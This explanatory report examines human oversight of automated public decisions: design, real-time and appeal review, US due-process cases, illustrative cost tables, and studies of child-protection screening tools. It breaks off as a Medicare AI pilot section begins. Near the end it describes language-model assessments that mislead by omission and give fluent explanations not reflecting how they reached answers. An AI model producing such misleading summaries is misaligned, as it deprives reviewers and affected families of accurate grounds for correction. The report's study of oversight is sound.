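# Points of human oversight in automated high-stakes public decisions

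## Three points at which people can oversee an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that either makes a decision about a person or gives an official a score or recommendation to use in making one. Governments in many countries use these systems in deciding who gets a welfare payment, which families social workers investigate, which treatments a public insurer pays for and who owes the state money. Some systems apply rules that people wrote in advance, such as an income limit. Others use machine learning, in which a program finds a pattern in past cases and applies it to new ones. A decision is high-stakes when it seriously affects someone's income, health, family, liberty or legal status.

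Automated decision systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human oversight, which can happen at three points. In design-stage involvement, people choose, test and approve the system's rules, data and limits before an agency starts to use it or changes it. In real-time review, a person checks or makes each decision before it takes effect. In post-decision review, a person in the agency, a tribunal or a court re-examines a decision the agency has already made and can overturn it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, divides oversight in much the same way.

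### One claim, from the rules to the courtroom

When a woman loses her job and applies for help with her rent, her claim depends on decisions made years before she fills in the form. A parliament passes an act, an agency writes regulations under it, and programmers turn the regulations into code. As the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron points out in *Technological Due Process* (2008), programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them, and the altered rule then works as a new policy that citizens can neither see nor debate. Automation can also influence which rules officials adopt. In Massachusetts, Citron reports, information technology specialists talked officials out of benefit rules that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

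If the system uses machine learning, the agency also has to choose which past cases to train it on and the score above which it will flag a claim. Unless the model is perfect, a lower cut-off means that fewer people get money they are not entitled to but more people who are entitled go without, and a higher one does the reverse. Choosing an acceptable error rate is therefore a value judgement, as *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* puts it, and someone makes it at the design stage, knowingly or not.

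The woman then applies. The software compares her stated income with tax records, finds a mismatch and recommends a refusal. Either the refusal goes out immediately or an official reviews it first. Real-time review has to happen between the recommendation and the final decision, a period that may last seconds or weeks. The EDPS regards this period as critical because a reviewer can still stop a bad output before it hurts anyone. When a reviewer departs from the recommendation, this is called an override.

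Post-decision review begins after the claimant receives a letter and her rent money doesn't arrive. She can ask the agency to look again, appeal to a tribunal, and after that perhaps go to court. If she wins, she gets redress, such as a corrected decision, repayment, compensation or an apology. But suppose the mismatch arose because the code counted her last month's wages as if she earned them every month. Winning her case doesn't change the code. Stopping the error for everyone else is called systemic correction, and it requires someone to report the finding to the people who maintain the system. In many appeal procedures, nobody is responsible for doing this.

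The people at these points may want different things. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strategic decision-maker, who introduces the system to serve long-term and societal goals, from a practical one, who oversees its recommendations case by case. For example, a manager may have bought the software to shorten queues, while the caseworker is dealing with a particular tenant.

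Claimants seem to want people involved at more than one point. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026) describes an experiment in which 43 participants used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and to apply for social housing. Some dealt with AI alone, some with AI supervised by a person, and some with a person advised by AI. In all three cases a hidden researcher played the part of the AI, a method known as a "Wizard of Oz" study. The measurements showed no significant difference between the three arrangements, though with so few participants only a large difference would have shown up. In interviews, people asked to talk to a human before the decision, so that they could explain their circumstances, and again afterwards, for help with an appeal.

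### "In the loop", "on the loop", "out of the loop"

Engineers and lawmakers usually use a different set of terms for oversight. In simplified form, a person is "in the loop" when the system cannot finish without them, "on the loop" when they watch it run and can step in, and "out of the loop" when it runs alone. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of these phrases and of a fourth, "human in command".

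In practice, people use "human in the loop" much more loosely. Technical writers mostly mean someone who prepares data or monitors the learning process during development, while regulators mean someone who supervises a finished system. *AI under supervision*, from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, defines the phrase broadly enough to cover both, including a doctor who uses AI for a first look at an X-ray and a worker who cleans the training data. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, also defines it broadly, as a design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into the system. If an agency promises a "human in the loop" in either of these broad senses, the woman with the rent claim learns almost nothing about whether anyone will read her file.

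*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) redefines "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision would be made, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision would be made anyway but the person could prevent or change it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. An older, widely used scale of automation treats this difference as one more step towards autonomy. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. The human's silence therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

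In the rent claim example, an official who must approve every refusal counts as a gate, even if she approves four hundred a day without opening one. Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop, however routine it is, and that a person can be in the loop without overseeing anything. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such empty sign-offs a practical worry. A supervisor who has two days to stop a refusal before it goes out automatically is a switch.

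They then sort the switches by time. Synchronous control can change the decision at hand. Asynchronous control, such as a weekly reading of the logs, can change only how the system treats later claims. Anticipatory control sets the boundaries in advance and revises them with experience. A check counts as synchronous if it comes before the decision takes effect, however many hours pass, as when the agency holds back a week's refusals until someone has checked the batch.

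This is a real improvement, but it describes the middle of the claim much better than the beginning or end. Baum and Laux deliberately leave out the developer's original design choices and audits after the fact. Ordinary appeals don't fit any of their three modes either. In an appeal, a tribunal reopens one decision that is already in force, whereas asynchronous control adjusts the system and leaves that decision alone. Classifying oversight by when it happens includes appeals, which are the part that matters to someone who has missed a rent payment.

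### A hearing before the loss or after it

American courts considered the same dividing line, the moment a decision takes effect, long before software made the decisions. In the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), twenty New York City residents complained that officials had cut off their welfare payments, or were about to, without due process of law, the fair procedure that the Constitution requires before a state takes away something a person has a right to. When they sued, the city gave no notice or hearing before stopping payments. It introduced a procedure only after the suits began, and the Court had to decide whether that procedure was good enough.

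A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility first discussed those doubts with the recipient, then recommended termination to a unit supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, he sent the recipient a letter giving the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, payment stopped at once. The recipient could get a "fair hearing" only after that, appearing in person before an independent state hearing officer to give evidence aloud and cross-examine witnesses. A recipient who won the hearing received all the money the city had wrongly withheld, and one who lost could go to court.

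Three officials looked at each contested case before payments stopped, which is more real-time review than many automated systems have today. The U.S. Supreme Court still found this inadequate because the recipient could not appear in person before the official who decided. The Court required a hearing before termination, with notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and confront witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who had taken no part in the original decision. It did not require a full trial or a free lawyer.

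The Court rejected the city's scheme even though it offered back pay, and its reasoning is relevant to every system that relies on appeals. Cutting off welfare during a dispute may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who has to spend the day finding food is also less able to contest the decision, so losing benefits weakens the appeal as a remedy. State rules called for a hearing within ten working days of the request and a decision within twelve more, but counsel conceded at oral argument that the state did not keep to these limits. The Court found that the recipient's need clearly outweighed the extra expense to the government.

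Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court turned that weighing into a general test with three factors. A court considers the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of any additional safeguard; and the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort the safeguard would require. The case concerned Social Security disability benefits, and this time the government won. Eligibility for those benefits did not depend on being poor, and the decisions rested largely on medical reports, so the Court thought a hearing after the cut-off was enough. Under *Mathews*, an agency can therefore hold its fullest review after the decision when people can bear the wait, mistakes are unlikely and an earlier hearing would be expensive.

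Each of those conditions can change. Parkin's *Adaptable Due Process* lists changes that have affected welfare hearings in the decades since *Goldberg*. A 1996 federal law created strong new incentives to reduce the number of recipients. More recipients now have jobs, so they would have to miss work, and perhaps risk the job, to attend a hearing. Cuts in legal aid have made them unlikely to have a lawyer there, and agencies can now end benefits based on automated eligibility findings that recipients struggle to challenge. A hearing that made sense in 1970 may protect recipients much less today, even if its rules haven't changed.

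### Citron's objection to hearings

Citron takes the doubt further, arguing that hearings suit automated systems badly whether they come before or after the loss. American administrative law had two separate checks on agencies. When an agency made a rule for everyone, the public could comment on it; when it decided about one person, that person could have a hearing. Software combines rulemaking with individual decisions. The public doesn't get to comment on the programmer's version of the rule because it looks like mere implementation, and hearings don't review it because they concern one person's case.

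The hearing also has weaknesses. Poor notices leave people unsure what they would be contesting, so some never ask for one. When Citron wrote, the benefit systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so hearing officers had little to examine. Officers may also presume that the computer is right. An expert who had studied the software could weaken that presumption, but experts are expensive, and here the *Mathews* test works against the claimant.

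Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert would charge $30,000 to find out why the software refused a $3,000 payment. In a single hearing, the fee is ten times the payment, so a court that weighs costs against benefits will refuse the request. But if the same fault has affected 2,000 people, $6 million is at stake and the fee comes to $15 per person. The fee is large and paid once, while the benefit of fixing the fault is divided among many people who are not part of the hearing. Courts can therefore have a sensible reason to refuse the expert in each of the 2,000 hearings and still leave the fault in place.

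She proposes replacing part of the contest between claimant and agency with an "inquisitorial model of quality control", in which officials look for faults themselves. She would also open the embedded rules to scrutiny. Most of this work belongs at the design stage. In a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) set a condition that applies before the design stage: agencies should adopt such tools only when the tools strengthen the foundations of the agency's legitimacy.

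Green (2021) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to human review after the fact puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. The remedy can be slow even for those who ask. Verboeket and Van den Brink (2026) write in *Netherlands* that Dutch law lets a citizen appeal against an individual administrative decision, but an authority's choice to use an algorithm does not legally count as such a decision, so a challenge to the system itself has to go to the civil courts.

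The objection is strongest where the fault lies in the rules or the code. It has much less force where the dispute is about a fact peculiar to one person. Juan DeJesus, one of the plaintiffs in *Goldberg*, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction. He said he didn't use drugs. No amount of testing at the design stage could have settled that, and somebody had to listen to him. (The city restored his money the day after he filed his complaint, but the U.S. Supreme Court found nothing in the record to show that anyone had resolved the factual question.)

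### Counting the cost of a corrected error

Four measures make the three points comparable. Cost per decision is the total spending on oversight divided by the total number of decisions. Cost per error corrected is the same spending divided by the number of errors that oversight prevents or reverses. Time to correction runs from the day a wrong decision takes effect to the day the person gets what they were due. The share of errors corrected is the fraction of all errors that oversight prevents or reverses.

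In this invented example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5% of them, or 5,000, wrong. Real-time review costs $20 a case and catches 40% of the errors. If the agency relies on appeals instead, 10% of the people it wrongs appeal, each appeal costs $500, and 80% succeed. Design work costs $500,000 and cuts the error rate from 5% to 3%. For simplicity, reviewers never overturn a correct decision, and only people who were wronged appeal.

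| Oversight | Total cost | Cost per decision | Errors corrected | Share corrected | Cost per error corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design-stage involvement | $500,000 | $5.00 | 2,000 | 40% | $250 | 3,000 |
| Real-time review | $2,000,000 | $20.00 | 2,000 | 40% | $1,000 | 3,000 |
| Post-decision review | $250,000 | $2.50 | 400 | 8% | $625 | 4,600 |
| All three in sequence | $2,590,000 | $25.90 | 3,344 | 67% | about $775 | 1,656 |

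Design work and real-time review remove the same number of errors here, but review costs four times as much because the agency also pays to check the 95,000 correct decisions. Appeals cost the least only because so few people file them. Of the 5,000 people who receive wrong decisions, 4,500 never appeal and another 100 appeal and lose. An agency that looked only at its budget could easily mistake the low number of appeals for a sign that its decisions are accurate.

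The last row takes the three in order. Design work leaves 3,000 errors. Reviewers catch 40% of those, which is 1,200, and leave 1,800. Of these people 180 appeal and 144 win, so 1,656 errors survive everything. Real-time review has meanwhile become dearer for what it achieves: the agency still pays $2 million for it, but each error caught now costs $1,667 instead of $1,000, since there are fewer to find. The better the system, the harder it is to justify checking every case on cost alone. (The sum also assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the ones that design work removed, which is probably generous.)

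The three points also differ in how long an error affects someone, which the dollar figures don't measure. Errors that designers prevent or reviewers catch never take effect, although review may slow down every claim, including the correct ones. A person who appeals goes without the money until the appeal is decided. Under the limits in *Goldberg*, which New York admitted it did not meet, that would be up to 22 working days from the request.

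The cost of correcting an error through appeals is also the number in the table most sensitive to assumptions. If 500 people who were correctly refused also appeal and lose, the total cost doubles to $500,000 while the number of corrected errors stays at 400. Each correction then costs $1,250, making appeals the most expensive of the three.

The ranking changes if there are 1,000 decisions instead of 100,000 and everything else is as it was at the start. There are now 50 errors. Real-time review catches 20 of them for $20,000, which is still $1,000 each. Five people appeal and four win, at a cost of $2,500, which is still $625 per correction. Design work also removes 20 errors, but it still costs $500,000, or $25,000 per error. It goes from the cheapest option to by far the most expensive because its fixed cost is spread over fewer decisions, which is also why the expert's fee looked absurd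 in a single hearing.

Design work removes two errors in every hundred decisions, so its cost per error removed falls as decisions accumulate. It matches the cost of real-time review at 25,000 decisions and that of appeals at 40,000. An office that decides 100,000 claims a year reaches both totals within five months. An office that decides 1,000 a year would need forty years to reach the second, and the legislature would almost certainly have rewritten the rules by then.

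## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes? Child-protection screening and controlled experiments

The cost comparison assumed that real-time reviewers catch 40% of errors. That figure was invented, and the case for or against real-time review depends mostly on the true one. Some of the best evidence comes from American child-protection hotlines, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect justify a home visit. In several counties, staff now see a machine-learning score when they make this decision. In one county, some of the scores were wrong for a time, which let researchers study how staff responded to them.

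### How the Allegheny tool works

That county is Allegheny, in Pennsylvania. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 and still uses it. It was the first tool of its kind in child welfare, according to DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

The tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years of a report, and expresses this as a score from 1 to 20. Its developers looked for patterns in nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, using some 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier reports about the family (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and displayed whichever score was higher. The county later dropped this second prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

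When a teacher phones to report that a boy keeps coming to school hungry, a call screener records the allegation, identifies who lives in the household and looks them up in the county's records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the next steps under the first version of the tool. The screener assessed the risk and recommended whether to investigate, and only then ran the tool. A supervisor received the report, the recommendation and the score, and made the decision. If the family had several children, the supervisor saw the score of the child at highest risk.

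State law requires staff to investigate every allegation of physical or sexual abuse, whatever the score, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). Staff have discretion over all other reports, including those of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. These discretionary reports made up about 82% of the total after the tool was introduced.

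The software fills in a default answer for some reports. At first, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which a supervisor could override despite its name. Now, if at least one child is under 16, the software hides a score that high and displays a "high-risk protocol" label, which sets the default to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it displays a "low-risk protocol" label, which sets the default to dismiss the report. Supervisors regularly change these defaults, and a person still makes every decision, more than 80 a day. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

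Before 2016, staff had the same records but no score. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones, and the county cites this as a reason for having the tool. The comparison is a little circular because the tool calculated those risk levels.

### When the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been returning zeros where a family's records contained other values, so the tool had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding cases in which staff had no choice.

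Automation bias can lead a screener to make an error of omission, dismissing a dangerous case because the score is low, or an error of commission, sending an investigator to a safe family because the score is high. To look for both, De-Arteaga and colleagues grouped reports with similar displayed scores but different correct ones. If staff followed only the displayed score, they would investigate the reports in a group at the same rate, whatever the correct scores were.

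Child-protection staff often caught scores that were too low. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these decisions, as more than half of the families whose scores were too low received services after an investigation, compared with 15% of the rest. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a truly high-scoring case as when the flag appeared correctly.

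Staff corrected scores that were too high less than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all reports that displayed a mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake, so they were more sceptical of the false flags but still followed more than half of them. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, for reasons that the score ignores. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that staff recognised an overestimate. The results are therefore more encouraging for children in danger than for parents facing needless investigations.

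The study can't supply a true catch rate to replace the invented 40%, because its "correct" score is only a prediction and the outcome isn't known for every home that staff decided not to visit. It does show that staff weren't automatically accepting the tool's scores. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but among reports with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

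The screeners seem to have corrected a fault they didn't know about mainly because they could still hear the allegation and open the family's records, where the missing history was intact. They had also learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* gives some support for this worry, reporting that less experienced screeners in such a hotline follow the score more closely than colleagues who made decisions before the tool existed. If an agency stops teaching screeners to judge cases without a score, good oversight may last only a few years.

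The county's screeners improved some decisions by correcting individual cases, but this didn't lead them to the fault. The tool displayed only a score, without the values behind it, so a screener who disagreed with a score of 12 couldn't see that the software had counted three earlier reports as none. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the problem if they had seen those values, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

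An agency learns much less from override rates than from this comparison. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the automatic flag 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. Staff therefore did not follow every flag, but they could have produced the same percentage by overriding flags at random.

### Did the screeners reduce racial gaps?

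Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if Allegheny had let the tool decide alone, which the county has never done. They assumed that the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, and compared the result with the staff's actual decisions. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations for 35,697 children in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, and these newer figures are preferable to the originals.

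| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

With staff making the decisions, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 10.8 percentage points smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. Some of that difference may come from the cut-off, because investigating everyone who scored 15 or more would have covered 58% of all the children, far more than the staff investigated. But the relative gap also shrank. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16% more likely under the staff's decisions.

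The table shows almost the same gap for staff with the tool as for staff without it. Staff with the tool kept the software's disparity from reaching families, which is a real achievement, but families would not have faced that disparity if the county hadn't bought the software. Evaluations of the tool's effect on the gap are mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in either direction. An evaluation of a later version, summarised by Allegheny County DHS, estimated that the gap in investigations narrowed by 32%, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

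In interviews, screeners told Cheng and colleagues that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool couldn't know. The tool predicts removal within two years, mostly from information about the past, while a screener has to decide whether today's allegation calls for a visit, so their accuracy is hard to compare. In the original analysis, the tool alone predicted its target outcomes more accurately than the staff did, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate, which seems right because a change in data cleaning can reverse the result.

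### A randomised trial in Colorado

All of this evidence comes from comparing cases after the fact. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Staff could see a score for a randomly chosen half of households and no score for the rest. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

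Larimer makes these decisions in teams. About five workers meet on a weekday morning, read out the allegation, look through the family's records and discuss the case until they agree. They investigate about 30% of reports. In the trial, they consulted the score only after someone had read the allegation aloud, and they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The developers deliberately built the tool to use the family's history with the agency and not the current allegation.

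The model's predictions were useful but far from certain. Given a child whom authorities later removed from home and one whom they didn't, it would score the removed child higher about 76% of the time. Children with the maximum score of 20 had a 48% chance of removal within two years. More than half of them would stay at home for that period, which is one reason to have people interpret the score.

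Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the screeners nor the tool's developers had. They combined six types of hospital visit often linked to maltreatment into one index. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome for each child | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
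|---|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | 0 by definition | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Being in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |
| High-priority hospital admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
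| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

Every outcome moved in the right direction, which is reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure of 21% fewer injury admissions suggests. The effect was not statistically significant for any single type of visit. It was barely significant for the combined index, and the researchers had specified the index's six parts in advance but not the formula for combining them. They also hadn't planned the analysis that produced the striking result for the worst 1%. The overall effect is modest but not trivial. Children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, and the tool's effect was about a ninth of that.

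Staff with the score investigated different children, but not more children overall or more high-scoring ones. The children they decided not to visit later came to less harm than those turned away by staff without the score, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this difference was again not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The investigators they sent were more likely to find an injury, by about five percentage points on a base of 6%. According to meeting notes, teams with the score talked more about siblings, custody and what had changed since the last report, which may explain these results. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of the past let staff concentrate on the present. Consistent with this, the benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases.

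The racial results point the same way as Allegheny's but rest on few children. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-risk children, a gap that nearly vanished when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The estimated 50% to 80% reductions in health disparities were not statistically significant.

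The trial also provides limited evidence about oversight. It compared people who had a score with people who didn't, so it tested whether a machine improves human decisions. To judge whether people improve a machine's decisions, the researchers had to estimate what the tool would have done alone. They assumed that it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores and, in its favour, that the children it skipped would have been no worse off. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the teams still did slightly better than the tool at reducing child harm, but the difference could be due to chance. Human judgement had a clearer benefit in deciding whom to investigate. The tool alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for them.

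Douglas County, also in Colorado, recorded its meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts covering 207 reports, some with a score and some without. Staff took notice of very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they usually explained it away, saying the tool put too much weight on old history or lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

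That looks like the opposite of automation bias, but it isn't obviously good. A team can always object that the tool lacks context, and sometimes the objection is correct. A team that uses it to dismiss any inconvenient score will reject useful warnings as well as errors. If the score helped in Larimer, it may have done so earlier in the discussion, by changing what people asked about before they settled on an answer.

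### Where reviewers did worse

Child-protection staff appear to be unusually good at catching a system's mistakes compared with people in other fields. Research on automation bias began largely with pilots and operators of industrial systems, who sometimes missed a fault because no alarm had sounded. In the earlier studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on the machine too much, while having to answer for the decision made them rely on it less. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make a mistake stop listening to it even when it is more accurate than they are. In studies of people making predictions with a machine's help, they often did better than they did alone but still worse than the machine, and sometimes used its advice in ways that widened racial gaps.

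Kentucky judges deciding bail received a risk score and a recommendation on whether to release a defendant without bail. In Alex Albright's study, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, judges' decisions with the tool were more racially unequal than both their earlier decisions and the tool's recommendations. Judges more often overrode a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was Black. Researchers call this pattern selective adherence, in which reviewers accept advice that fits a stereotype and question advice that doesn't. Human review reduced the software's racial disparity in Allegheny and increased it in Kentucky, but a law that only requires human review would treat the two arrangements as equal.

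Reviewers can also differ in which errors they catch. In Maryland, judges sometimes received sentencing recommendations that contained clerical mistakes. They tended to discount those that were too harsh and, in violent cases, to accept those that were too lenient. Allegheny's screeners did nearly the reverse, catching scores that were too low and letting through more that were too high. Perhaps each group watched for the mistake it most feared making, which for a screener would be dismissing a report about a child who later dies.

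Some of the pessimism about reviewers comes from laboratory and online experiments. Grimon and Mills doubt that online experiments, such as Ben Green and Yiling Chen's in 2019, carry over to complicated social policy settings. Their doubt is reasonable for a setting like Allegheny, because volunteers in these experiments can't question a caller or open records. But many real reviewers can't either, so an experiment with only a bare file and a score may still be quite a good model of an office where a clerk approves refusals from a list.

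### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green later surveyed 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Of these, 23 are proposed or enacted laws, eight are official guidance and ten concern two controversial sets of tools, criminal justice risk assessments and the Allegheny tool. The paper uses "human oversight" to mean real-time review, in which a person exercises judgement when the algorithm produces its result. Green objects that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies allow governments to use systems they otherwise couldn't defend. The European Commission, for example, called human oversight "strictly necessary" when it proposed the EU's AI Act.

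If a rule says that a person makes the final decision, the agency and the software vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. A caseworker who had four minutes and a number on a screen is then held responsible for choices that other people made when they designed the system.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard, without leaving decisions to software alone. The process would have two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision, and show evidence that the planned form of human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If it can't, it shouldn't use the algorithm. Second, the agency would publish its justification, and could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. This would move most of the work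 to the design stage, as Citron also wanted, but agencies would also have to test real-time review at that stage.

The Allegheny case counts partly against the first objection, that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Its screeners performed one of the functions that Green doubts people can perform, in cases involving real families and a real fault. But they performed it unevenly and did not find the fault, so the objection still holds if it means that human oversight is unreliable, not that it is impossible.

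The objection about legitimacy fits Allegheny better. Allegheny County DHS cites the screeners' independence as evidence that it has used the tool prudently, so human discretion is part of its defence, though not all of it. The county also held a competitive procurement, consulted the community, commissioned an ethical review and paid for outside evaluations, which it published. These steps cover much of what Green asks for, but not the veto. In seven discussion groups, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others were mostly negative about such tools, and wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use them. The county's summary treats many of their worries as unjustified by the evidence. Under Green's second stage, officials would have had to persuade people like these participants before the launch.

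Demanding evidence first creates a practical problem. Nobody could have known how Allegheny's screeners would handle wrong scores until they had the tool, and an experiment with volunteers would probably have given the wrong answer. Read strictly, Green's rule might have blocked the Larimer trial, which produced the kind of evidence the rule requires. A sensible version would let an agency run a limited trial with a control group and an end date, but allow nothing larger until the results were in.

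### What the reviewer has besides the score

In the cases that went well, the reviewer knew something that the software didn't. Allegheny's screeners had the phone call and the original records. Larimer's teams had the allegation, which the developers had kept out of the model partly to remind staff that their own judgement mattered. A reviewer who sees only the score, or the same data that produced it, can check the arithmetic but has little basis for disagreeing. The same applies to the clinicians who must approve every refusal in Medicare's AI pilot if they see only the machine's output.

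Using that knowledge takes time. In Larimer, teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of the reports whose timing the researchers could measure. With five people in the room, that is at least 75 minutes of staff time per decision. These long discussions were among the cases where the score helped most. Staff already held these meetings before the tool arrived, so the trial added little to the wage bill. The software cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. An agency that automates a decision to save labour would lose most of the saving if it then added a review like Larimer's.

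The authority to override a score doesn't help much if staff hesitate to use it. Allegheny's staff may override any score, yet some told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The county had anticipated this problem, and Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) has an entry on whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". Only half of the call screeners surveyed for Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and this doubt probably makes them less likely to follow the score automatically.

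Feedback is the weakest part of both systems. Screeners in Allegheny felt that managers discounted their comments on the tool, and many didn't know what data it used. Some reran it with slightly altered details to see what would happen. In Larimer, the best evidence of a missed case was in hospital records that the teams never saw, which made it hard for them to learn from their mistakes.

Families can't supply the feedback either, so there may be no useful redress unless someone corrects a bad score before staff act on it. An agency can close a needless investigation but can't undo the visit. When staff wrongly dismiss a report, the family often never learns that anyone made it, so nobody can appeal on the child's behalf.

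Newer software may take away the advantage these reviewers had. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, Sam Relins and Daniel Birks argue that general-purpose AI (the kind built on large language models) is harder to check than a single-purpose tool. A risk score makes a bounded claim, so researchers can measure how often it is wrong and for whom, but a written assessment has no such standard of correctness. Every sentence in it can be true while the whole misleads, because the model left out one fact or gave another too much weight. It can also come with a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence that it is safe.

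Their argument rests on how the models work rather than on an experiment with reviewers, but the fault in Allegheny's system shows why it is plausible. Screeners could correct a score calculated with missing history because they could still read that history themselves. If a language model had instead summarised the call and the records for them and left out the same three reports, the summary would still have read well, and a busy screener would have had no particular reason to open the file.

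## Medicare's AI pilot: a clinician must approve every refusal

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, began an AI pilot in 2026. The pilot's reviewers work for private companies that earn money when a refusal stands, whereas the child-protection teams were public employees deciding cases for their own county.

The pilot introduces prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Private insurers routinely require this, including those that run Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. It is rare in traditional Medicare, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Prior authorisation can prevent spending on unnecessary care, but it can also delay or block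 care that patients need.

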